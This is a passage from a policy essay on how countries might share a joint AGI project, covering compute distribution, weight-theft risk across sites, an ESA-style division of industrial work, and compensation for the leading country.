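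A joint project could spread its computing work across countries without splitting its largest training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Sites in other member countries could run many of the project's experiments and also answer users' queries, though answering queries would require keeping a copy of the finished model at those sites.

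Security is also hard to divide. The weights of a large model fit on a few disks, and a thief needs only one copy. If each site had a 2% chance of theft in a year and the risks were independent, nine countries with one site each would face a 17% chance of at least one theft. A country that insisted on hosting the weights would be asking the others to share that risk. Dividing the encryption key among the founders would protect only the stored copies.

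ESA's optional programmes look like a better template for a joint AGI project than any fixed percentage. One team, chosen on merit, could build the main model. At present that would almost certainly be an American company. Members could then decide how much to put into evaluation, power, medical applications or new chip factories, and expect work in proportion. Britain might buy a large part of the testing and Canada a large part of the power supply. But all the members would be paying for the core of the project while the leader's firms did nearly all of the work on it, the arrangement Germany refused from Dassault. The leader would have to make up for that, perhaps with guaranteed access to the finished model.

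Unlike most other payments a leader could offer, industrial work arrives before AGI does. A laggard that has been building and testing for five years has already earned its profits and trained its staff, whatever the leader does afterwards. But a sufficiently capable AI could take over the testing and much of the research, leaving those skills worth little. Power stations and data centres would still be useful, so a country that doubts the leader's promises should ask for those first.
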